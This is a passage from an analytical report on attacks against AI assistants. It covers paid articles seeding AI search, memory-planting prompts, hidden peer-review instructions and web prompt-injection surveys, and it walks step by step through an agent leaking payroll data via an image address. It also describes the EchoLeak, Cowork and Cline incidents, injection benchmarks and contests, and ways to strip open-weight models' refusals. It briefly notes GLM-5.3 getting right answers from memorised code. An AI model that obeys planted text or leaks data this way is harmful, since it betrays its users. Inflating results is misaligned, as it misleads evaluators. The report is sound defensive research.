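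In October 2026 the researchers asked nine Chinese and American assistants for recommendations in nine categories that the network targets. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Counting apparent copies on other sites raises the share to 7.2%, and counting every page that names the relevant client, including genuine coverage, raises it to 20%. The network was most visible in Wenxin, the search company Baidu's assistant, where its accounts had written 18% of the cited pages. The figure for ChatGPT was zero, though 16% of its cited pages named the client. The researchers chose questions that the network was trying to influence, so these percentages don't describe AI search in general.

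In one case, the answers repeated the network's wording. When the researchers asked Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, two of its three answers described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" with one of the network's clients as king. Of the answers' 98 references, 51 had the brand or this hierarchy in their titles.

It's much harder to tell how many recommendations the network changed. In a larger test with 14 clients and eight assistants, 52% of answers named the client and 68% named a leading brand in the same category. Tang and colleagues write in their abstract that the work demonstrates the effectiveness of paid placement, but the design doesn't support so strong a claim. Some clients are well-known enough to appear without any paid articles, and comparing clients with category leaders doesn't show how often that happens. Clients that published more articles also weren't named more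 often. Answers that cited a page naming the client did name the client more often (59%, against 15% for other answers). That is consistent with the articles working, but it would also happen if popular brands appeared in more pages and more answers.

The network also moved away from rankings after the broadcast, which had used them as its example. The share of ranking titles on its main Bilibili accounts fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. The bicycle brand's campaign switched within days, mainly to articles that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then presented the brand's "real" standing. It isn't clear from the titles alone whether the accounts were avoiding detection or the clients had begun to order something else.

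### Summary buttons, peer review and propaganda

Some companies try to plant recommendations for themselves in an AI assistant's memory. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to do this. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If this works, the assistant may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten clicking the button.

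These links work without role confusion because the planted text arrives as the user's own message. Even a model that perfectly distinguished users from web pages would treat it as the user's request. The companies were real businesses in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Microsoft counted attempts and says their success varied between assistants and over time. Its examples of serious harm, such as a business ruined by a biased investment tip, are hypothetical.

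In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* reported that academics had hidden instructions for AI systems used in peer review in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before journals or conferences accept them. The authors, from 14 institutions in eight countries, had used white text or tiny type to ask for favourable reviews. One defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who leave the work to a chatbot. That defence would be more convincing if the text had asked for an odd word that would expose the reviewer, rather than for praise. *Nikkei* didn't show that any paper was accepted because of the hidden text. If one was, it would have harmed authors who competed honestly for the same place.

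Propagandists may be trying to reach chatbots too. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes millions of articles a year but has few human readers, so researchers suspect that it writes for search engines and AI training data. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread and reported that they repeated the claims about a third of the time. Later that year, *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, by Alyukov and colleagues, reported a much lower rate in a test of four chatbots, with 5% of answers repeating disinformation and 8% referring to Pravda sites, often with a warning.

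The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly on subjects that reliable outlets have barely covered. If they're right, flooding the web does little for a propagandist on a well-reported subject such as the causes of the war in Ukraine. An invented story about a minor official is more likely to work, because for a while the only pages about it may be the propagandist's own.

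### Hidden commands on the open web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive to find out how common planted commands are. They looked for 3,963 typical phrases, then checked the matches, because many pages only discuss prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight pages per million.

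They then added injections from two search services for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387, and sorted them by apparent purpose:

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, for example by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detect bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
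| Steal data | 13 |

Some injections have several purposes, so the rows add up to more than the total. Most of the planted text is not meant to mislead the public. A writer who tells AI systems not to reuse her biography is not an attacker, though she uses the same technique. The promotional injections include 1,040 written to praise content or products, 502 to demand positive reviews and 48 to promote a job applicant.

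The researchers also tested whether the commands worked. They chose 100 pages, each with a different injection, and had 13 models summarise each page in four formats. The models followed the planted command in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Closed models did so in 5 of 800. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the models received plain text, which removes the signs that a command was hidden. Small models given plain text followed 8% of the commands. An AI search engine that reduces pages to plain text in step 3 may therefore be easier to manipulate.

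Google scanned several versions of the same archive and found a similar mixture of pranks, notes to AI summarisers, self-promotion and attempts to keep bots away. It found few attempts to steal data and little sophistication. Detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't say how many there were, so the increase in number could be small.

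Both surveys undercount because they looked for known phrases and the archive leaves out most social media. Khodayari and colleagues also note that a website can show a command only to AI visitors and serve the archive's crawler a page without it.

### Who gains and who loses

Sellers have the most obvious motive, because a recommendation is worth money and a paid article costs little. Propagandists want people to accept a claim without noticing where it came from, and an assistant that repeats the claim in its own neutral tone can help them do that. Fraudsters need only a few victims, so manipulating an answer could pay for itself even if it sends only one user in a thousand to a fake shop or hotline.

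Bad answers harm the users who act on them. They also harm honest competitors, because a short list of recommendations has room for only a few names. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that the same image technique can sabotage a rival's product. The company behind the assistant may lose its users' trust, but only if they discover the manipulation.

Text that is harmless in itself can still lead to serious harm. Health products account for 17% of the Chinese network's promotions for lesser-known brands, and financial services for 14%. One page the assistants cited tells patients with fatty livers to choose a particular brand of supplement and keep taking it. A model has no reason to refuse to discuss liver supplements, but a patient could be harmed by believing the page and putting off seeing a doctor. Chinese regulators therefore treat this kind of undisclosed promotion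 as a consumer-protection matter, under a law that requires advertising to be recognisable as advertising.

### The case that the harm so far is small

This case is strong for hidden commands. They are rare, only about a tenth of them promote anything, and closed models ignored more than 99% of the commands that Khodayari and colleagues tested. Microsoft and *Nikkei* found attempts but didn't show that they had hurt anyone. Google thinks attackers aren't yet using published research on data theft at scale.

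The average rate understates the risk, because attackers choose where to put their text. If the injected pages were spread at random, about one in 12,000 answers based on ten pages would include one. But a seller who plants a command in a page about quiet dishwashers only needs that page to turn up when someone asks about quiet dishwashers. The success rate is low partly because today's commands are crude. The experiments on role confusion suggest that a careful attacker could succeed much more often, at least against some models. Once assistants can send money or files, a single success may do far more harm than a bad recommendation.

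The case is weaker for paid articles and propaganda. Assistants do cite the Chinese network's articles, and the broadcast showed that such a service can get a nonexistent product recommended. But none of these studies tracked what people bought or believed after receiving a manipulated answer, so the size of the harm is unknown.

Some of that harm would happen without AI, because people who use an ordinary search engine also find fake reviews and paid rankings and sometimes believe them. The relevant measure is how much worse or better people do with an assistant than with ordinary search. An assistant could protect them by comparing more pages than they would bother to read. It could also mislead them by confidently repeating a claim from an account with nine followers without showing how weak the source is.

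## Hijacking assistants that can act

An assistant that only answers questions can mislead people, but they still have to act on what it tells them. An agent acts by itself, using permissions its user or operator gave it. Someone who gets instructions into an email agent's input can therefore use the mailbox owner's access without the password. The mail server receives what looks like an ordinary request from a program the owner authorised.

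Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has authority that the attacker lacks, and the attacker tricks it into using that authority for them. Agents that control a web browser are especially exposed because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker who influences the agent can exploit its ability to open web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. Most of these actions are ordinary, so refusal training does little to stop an outsider from ordering them.

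### From a received email to leaked data

Suppose an accountant uses an agent that can search her mailbox and her company's shared files.

1. An attacker sends her an email that looks like a supplier's query. Part of the text is meant for any AI system that reads it.
2. A week later she asks the agent which supplier queries are still open. It searches the mailbox and finds this email along with twenty others. She may never have opened it.
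3. The text enters the model's input, and the model treats part of it as a request from her, because of the role confusion described in the previous section.
4. The agent searches the shared files for payroll records, which she has permission to see.
5. The agent sends the records out. It might email them, or it might put them into the address of an image that her browser then loads, so that the attacker's server receives them in an ordinary web request.
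6. The agent gives her a correct list of open queries and doesn't mention payroll.

This leak requires an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted input, and can send data out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. Without access to private data, the agent would have nothing worth stealing. If it read only messages from colleagues, the attacker would first have to take over a colleague's account. If it couldn't send data outside the company, it might still collect the payroll records, but only the accountant would see them. The ability to send data out is easy to overlook, since an operator who stops an agent from sending email may forget that loading a picture also sends a request to whoever hosts it.

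An attacker who wants to do damage, rather than steal data, may not need all three. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a planted email that makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. No data leaves the company, but the user may miss the deadline. If an agent can delete files or approve payments, an attacker can misuse it as soon as it reads something they wrote.

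### EchoLeak and Claude Cowork

In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research team at the security firm Aim Security, disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's emails, documents and chats. The attack closely followed the steps above. An outsider sent an employee an email with instructions for Copilot planted in it. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it could put private data into an image address that the browser loaded automatically, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft had a filter for planted instructions, but the researchers got past it by wording the email as if it were meant for a human reader.

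Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak on a real product, but Microsoft said that no customers had been affected.

In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work on a user's own files. According to VentureBeat, instructions in a planted file made Cowork upload the user's private files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's servers. Cowork blocked most outgoing connections but allowed those to Anthropic's servers. Another researcher had reported the underlying weakness in a different Claude product months earlier. After the demonstration, Anthropic said it would update Cowork. Again, nobody reported a victim.

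In both cases the data left through a service that the developer trusted. EchoLeak bypassed Microsoft's restrictions on image addresses by using one of Microsoft's own services, and the Cowork attack used one of Anthropic's. A list of approved destinations removes the third condition only if an attacker can't collect data from any of them.

### A real attack on a coding tool's users

Cline is an AI coding tool whose developers used an agent to sort bug reports. Anyone could file a report, so the agent read untrusted input. It could also run commands on a system where an intruder could reach the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could hijack the agent with a bug report and then get those credentials. He told Cline's developers on 1 January 2026, got no answer, and published his findings on 9 February.

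Cline then quickly removed the agent but missed one credential when it revoked the others. On 17 February somebody used a stolen credential, apparently obtained this way, to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on users' computers. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

The harm was small because OpenClaw isn't malware and there were no reports of stolen data. But the intruder could just as easily have installed malware. The people affected had never used the bug-sorting agent, and most wouldn't have known it existed. A hijacked agent can harm many people besides its user if it can reach something they depend on.

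These cases show that the attack works on real products and that at least one attacker has probably used it. They can't show how often it works, partly because the user may still get a normal answer when a hijack succeeds. To measure that, researchers have to attack agents and count how many attacks succeed.

### The first benchmarks

InjecAgent, which Zhan and colleagues published in 2024, was one of the first large tests of agent hijacking. It has 1,054 cases in which a tool returns a result containing an attacker's instruction to the agent. Some instructions are meant to harm the user directly, and others to steal private data. An agent built on GPT-4 followed the instruction in 24% of cases, and wording the instruction more forcefully nearly doubled that rate.

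AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), tests agents on whole tasks, such as managing email or a bank account, in simulated workplaces. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases in which an attacker tries to divert the agent. It also measures whether the agent finishes the user's task, because an agent that does nothing would score perfectly on security. AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than a quarter of cases.

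Rates like these depend heavily on the attacker. In January 2025, the US institute now called CAISI used AgentDojo to attack an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Technical Blog* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while a new one that testers had developed for this agent succeeded 81% of the time. Both tests used the same agent, so the low success rate of known attacks was of little use in predicting how well new ones would work.

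CAISI tests hijacking and jailbreaking separately. Its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on American frontier models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that hijackers could more easily get DeepSeek's models to send phishing emails, run malware and leak login details. To test jailbreaking, the testers made openly malicious requests themselves, using a common jailbreak. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of these requests, and the American models with 8%.

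### Contests with human attackers

Public contests reduce the problem of stale attacks because people can keep inventing new ones. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a contest run by the security company Gray Swan in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents wrote code, used a computer's screen and mouse, or called tools such as a shop's order system. To win, an attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final answer to the user.

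Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated steadily throughout the contest, so the attackers weren't running out of ideas. Some methods worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. CAISI, which worked on the analysis, notes that attacks developed against the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but attacks developed against weaker models rarely worked on more robust ones.

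These percentages depend on what counts as an attempt. Contestants could read an agent's reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The figures for an earlier Gray Swan contest have the same problem. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports 1.8 million attacks, of which about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded, but it also gives success rates of 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. An overall rate can't be lower than the rates for both of its parts, so those two figures must be based on something other than all attempts.

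Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to attacks in a single turn. That's reasonable in one respect, because the contestants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a real attacker would have to guess both. But the average also includes beginners' failures, so a skilled attacker could do better than the average contestant even with less information.

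### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 measures, including prompt injection. According to iAfrica, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, the lowest rate, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The rate for Gemini 4 Carbon was 2.5%, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Fakti.bg reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones.

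UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the 2.3% figure as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks, so it isn't the chance that a single attack succeeds. Anthropic used a similar measure in July. TechFeed describes a benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. Against Claude Opus 5, single attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time, and the rate rose to 2.0% when the attacker could try 15. That 2.0% shouldn't be ranked ahead of Argon's 2.3%, because the two figures come from different runs and perhaps from different attacks.

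Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, so there is no sign that the partnership helped Nvidia there. The tracker also gives outsiders information missing from developers' own reports. When VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in 2026, Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of agent, OpenAI for one and Google for none, while Meta relied on AgentDojo.

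Results from other tests differ widely. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models as company agents in 147 scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. Cohen and Segal work for Alice, a security firm that sells protection for AI systems, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make the result wrong. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. With only 129 scenarios tested, Opus 5 could still fail in up to about 2% of similar scenarios.

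The safeguards around a model also affect how often attacks succeed. Anthropic reported that in an earlier test of its browser extension, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. A company that uses the same model but builds its own agent doesn't automatically get the lower attack success rate.

### The same success rate under the two threats

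Suppose each attack attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, independent of the others. One attacker is a user who wants forbidden instructions from a chatbot. Another has planted a command on a popular web page that 100,000 people's agents will read.

| Situation | Result at 0.1% | Result at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| User with 20 attempts before a ban | 2% chance of getting the content | 0.2% chance |
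| User with 1,000 attempts | 63% chance | 10% chance |
| Page that 100,000 agents read once each | About 100 hijacked agents | About 10 hijacked agents |

The user needs only one success, so the risk depends on how long they can keep trying before a ban, as in the earlier example with a 5% rate. A tenfold lower success rate greatly reduces the chance that someone succeeds within 1,000 attempts, but someone who can make 10,000 attempts again has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

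An attacker who plants instructions in a web page doesn't have to try again, because each reading brings a new potential victim. The measure that matters is the expected number of victims, which falls in direct proportion to the attack's success rate. Banning accounts doesn't help, since the attacker may not have one. A success rate of 0.1% is a small risk for one person reading one page, but over 100,000 readings it means about 100 hijacked agents.

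Not every hijacked agent does harm. If 5% of the 100,000 agents had both private data and a way to send it out, the page would cause about five leaks at the higher success rate. The number of agents with dangerous permissions matters as much as the success rate, and a model benchmark doesn't measure that number.

The tracker's figures allow 15 attacks, but each agent in the example reads only one, so the figures need converting to per-attack rates. If the attacks were independent, Argon's 2.3% within 15 attacks would mean about 0.16% per attack, and Nemotron's 94.3% would mean about 17%. Over 100,000 readings, that is roughly 160 hijacked agents for Argon and 17,000 for Nemotron. The gap between the two models is more than a hundredfold per attack but only about fortyfold in the published figures, because a success rate can't go above 100% however many attacks are allowed.

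Repeated prompt injection attempts aren't fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack worked 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten worked 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 worked 63% of the time. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Extra attempts still help a lot, but less than they would if they were independent, presumably because some situations are easy to attack and others very hard.

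When 100,000 agents read the same web page, their outcomes are not independent, partly because many of them run on the same model. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that every text works on one agent in a thousand, or that one text in a thousand works on nearly every agent. In the second case, most attackers fail completely, but the rare attacker who finds a working text hijacks almost every agent, at least until the developer notices and fixes the flaw.

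An attacker can also improve their odds by opening an account, setting up the same agent and trying texts on it until one works, then publishing only that one. Because these retries happen in private, a developer who wants to catch them has to look for people attacking their own agents. Someone who wants one particular executive's mailbox can prepare the same way. That attacker has only one victim and needs only one success, much like the user with the chatbot, but every failed email gives the victim's company a chance to notice.

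An informal challenge described by Willison (2026) suggests that models have become harder to hijack. People emailed an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret, and all of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. The agent had explicit rules against obeying commands in email, and Willison thinks that developers' training against such attacks is working. The result is reassuring for a single user, but it is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.05% per attempt, or 50 successes in 100,000 attempts. The challenge also tested only one agent with one set of rules, so another person's agent might do worse.

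### Whether robustness to one attack carries over

In principle, a model could fully resist one threat and have no defence against the other. A model resists jailbreaks by recognising that a request is dangerous, whoever makes it, and resists hijacking by recognising that a request comes from the wrong source, even if the request is harmless. The earlier case of the forwarded files showed how a model can resist jailbreaks but not hijacking. Conversely, a model that obeyed only its user would be immune to planted text but would build malware if the user asked.

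The two abilities overlap. An agent may refuse a planted instruction to install malware because the action is harmful, without noticing where the instruction came from. Dziemian and colleagues designed their harmful actions to resemble the agent's ordinary work, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests has fewer signs of harm to detect. But the overlap may be smaller for agents than for chatbots. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and concluded that safety training doesn't reliably carry over once a model has tools, memory and autonomy.

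There is some evidence that models that resist jailbreaks better also resist hijacking better. DeepSeek's model did much worse than American ones on both of CAISI's tests. Moonshot's Kimi models also seem weak in both areas. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive hacking, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was among the easiest models to hijack on Gray Swan's tracker. By contrast, Claude Fable 5 withstood FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic's models were near the top of the tracker. A likely explanation is that developers that spend heavily on one kind of security tend to spend on the other too.

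The pattern is weaker among the leading developers. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. They tested jailbreaking separately from the instruction hierarchy, which is whether a model puts the operator's instructions above the user's. In OpenAI's tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models slightly outperformed OpenAI's o3 on the instruction hierarchy but did worse on jailbreaking. This is unusually good evidence because the same testers ran both kinds of test on the same models in the same period. However, the hierarchy tests mostly covered conflicts between the operator's and the user's instructions, which differ from conflicts between the user's instructions and those on a web page.

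Google's results may show an even sharper split. FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, and Gemini 4 Argon had the best injection result on the tracker in December. But these are different generations of the model, so Google may have improved both kinds of security in between. In Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)*, 12% of planted emails hijacked Gemini 3.1 Pro itself, compared with 20% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 6% each for the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, and 2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Two open-weight models thus did better than two closed ones, against the general pattern on the tracker, but with 50 emails the difference between 20% and 6% is ten emails against three. To settle the question, someone would have to run both kinds of test on the same versions of many models at the same time.

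Two tests of the same threat can give different results. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* covers 15 closed models that Cisco attacked with single messages and with longer conversations. The article calls these attacks prompt injections, but the testers typed them directly to the models and the targets included hate speech, so many were jailbreaks under the definition used here. Against GPT-5.4, 2.7% of the single messages and 24.7% of the conversations succeeded, while for Amazon's Nova Micro the rate fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. Cisco found no consistent ranking between the two tests. If a model's resistance to single messages is so unreliable a guide to its resistance in longer conversations, a jailbreak score is a poor substitute for testing whether a stranger's email can take over an agent.

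## Why jailbreak a commercial model when others can be downloaded

Someone who wants harmful content doesn't have to get it from Claude or ChatGPT. They can download an open-weight model and run it where no company can read their requests or close their account. If that works equally well, stronger safeguards on commercial models may protect nobody. This reasoning, the substitution argument, has three premises and a conclusion:

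1. Attackers can cheaply remove an open-weight model's safeguards.
2. The model can then do the harmful task they have in mind.
3. They can obtain the model and run it.
4. Protecting closed models therefore prevents little harm.

Van hamme, in *Jailbreaking*, an essay from a security group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, argues that attackers choose the easiest method. An attacker who relies on a clever prompt has to find a new one whenever the developer improves its defences, while one who alters a downloaded model does the work only once. People also share already altered models on Hugging Face, the main website for open models. He also says that a jailbreak yields little that search engines and textbooks don't, so he partly agrees with the companies that, in his words, "do not care about jailbreaking". He expects this to change as people let models write software, make payments and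 send messages by themselves. His references end in 2024, and some of this has happened since.

His point about search engines is a separate argument. If models give attackers nothing they couldn't find with a search engine, open-weight models are harmless too, and nobody needs a substitute for a commercial model. The substitution argument is more interesting if models do help attackers, because then it matters which models they can get that help from.

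### Removing the safeguards

The first premise has the best support. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it permanently loses the control that monitoring, classifiers and bans depend on. Refusal training remains, but people with the parameters can often reverse it easily.

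Testers often don't need to remove an open-weight model's safeguards to get it to comply. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks, and it refused none of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks but complied when the testers tried again.

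*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Irregular's result is even worse for GLM-5.3.

Anthropic also made an altered copy of GLM-5.3 by abliteration, an edit to a model's parameters that weakens its refusals. The copy could still do most of its normal tasks, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), so an attacker who takes this route may avoid much of the jailbreak tax. They also don't have to worry about updates, because Z.ai can't change a copy on someone else's computer. Anthropic, by contrast, could train a new classifier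 to block the technique that Amazon's researchers found.

Removing a model's refusals only gives access to what the model has already learned. If a developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data, the model has less of it to provide, although an attacker can still give the model documents to work from.

### How far open models lag behind

Any recent open-weight model can write love letters for a romance scam. Whether one can do a harder harmful task depends on how far the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones.

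Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The gap was eight points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, so open models were roughly keeping pace but not catching up.

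In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind commercial ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3, using a version of Epoch's index that measures hacking ability.

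Open models may therefore be further behind on long operations than on short tasks. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to maximize their performance. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, similarly criticizes Epoch's index and CAISI's comparisons for running every model in the same simple setup rather than in the coding tools their developers train them to use.

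If open models lag closed models by six months, they can do a task about six months after closed models first could. Suppose closed models became able to do some harmful task in January. By July an open model can do it too, so the safeguards on closed models delay misuse by six months for anyone who can run the open one.

Safeguards on closed models no longer keep some serious hacking abilities from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because it could build complete exploits (working attacks on a software flaw) by itself. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a comparable closed model, to the public with strong safeguards. Kumari reports that in a test on flaws in Google's Chrome browser, Mythos Preview built complete exploits in 56 of 410 attempts and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 50. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)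 reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. After that, anyone could download them. Fable 5's safeguards therefore kept this level of hacking from the public for less than three months.

GLM-5.3's scores may slightly overstate its ability. When Irregular had it look for flaws planted in open-source code, the model had often seen the original code in training, and its memory of that code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Help Net Security notes that Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models. Memory can't explain all of GLM-5.3's success, because Anthropic's researchers also used it to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and in wireless and graphics drivers.

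Other open models are weaker. On the same Chrome test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to CAISI, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. These scores include credit for partial progress, so they aren't comparable with the counts of complete exploits.

There is less evidence outside hacking. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory problems in biology, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. But Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit when novices used models from summer 2025 for work in a real laboratory, so the open model may have been an almost perfect substitute for a closed model that was not much help.

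### The cost of running a downloaded model

Running a large model costs money, even if downloading it is free. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If each takes up one byte, the model needs 320 gigabytes of memory, about ten times what a top gaming card has. An attacker could rent a server with eight data-centre chips for $24 an hour, or about $4,000 a week, assuming each chip costs $3 an hour.

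Smaller models are cheaper to run but less capable. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year or less (*Open-weight models*). An attacker with a good home computer is therefore perhaps a year behind the best closed models, while one who rents a server is closer to six months behind.

The cheapest way to use a large open model is to pay a company that already runs it. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at their developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But that company can log requests and ban users, so the attacker loses much of the privacy that made open models attractive.

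An attacker also needs some skill. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit. The model ran for eight hours, cost $20.40 in fees and needed only 20 minutes of a person's attention. But that person presumably knew a lot about security, and a beginner might not have known what to do.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested an attack on users of the Firefox browser. Its maker, Mozilla, publishes the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. GLM-5.3 did this for six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 of computing each, which a criminal gang can easily afford. Anyone who opened the attacker's web page could have exposed their files and saved passwords.

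The third premise therefore holds for organised criminals and for anyone used to running servers. It is weaker for the inexperienced users whom GAO's investigators imitated. These users can open a chatbot account in minutes but might never manage to set up a large open model.

### What criminals actually use

OpenAI and Anthropic keep finding misuse of their commercial models, from romance scams to the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which suggests that open models are not a good substitute for many attackers. GTG-1002's operators were professionals who could surely have run an open model. But when they attacked in September 2025, open models were six to ten months behind commercial ones in hacking, by AISI's measurements, and that gap seems to matter most in a long automated operation.

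Criminals also sell chatbots to each other. WormGPT, which appeared in 2023, was supposedly built on an old open-weight model. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later services with the same name. One ran on an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The other passed its customers' requests to xAI's Grok, a closed model, along with instructions that jailbroke it. So even sellers of uncensored chatbots sometimes find it easier to jailbreak a commercial model than to run their own.

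Other attackers steal access to commercial models. In a lawsuit that began in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of using customers' login credentials, found in public sources, to get into its AI services. The group's members built tools to get past the safeguards and resold the access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Open-weight image generators were already available, but a stolen account gives the attacker a good model on someone else's hardware. The customer pays the bill, and any ban applies to the customer's account.

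These cases show that closed models still attract criminals, but not how many criminals have switched to open ones. A company can find misuse on its own service, but nobody can monitor what people do with a downloaded copy. Bengio and colleagues write that AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common they are remains limited.

### What FAR.AI's prices measure

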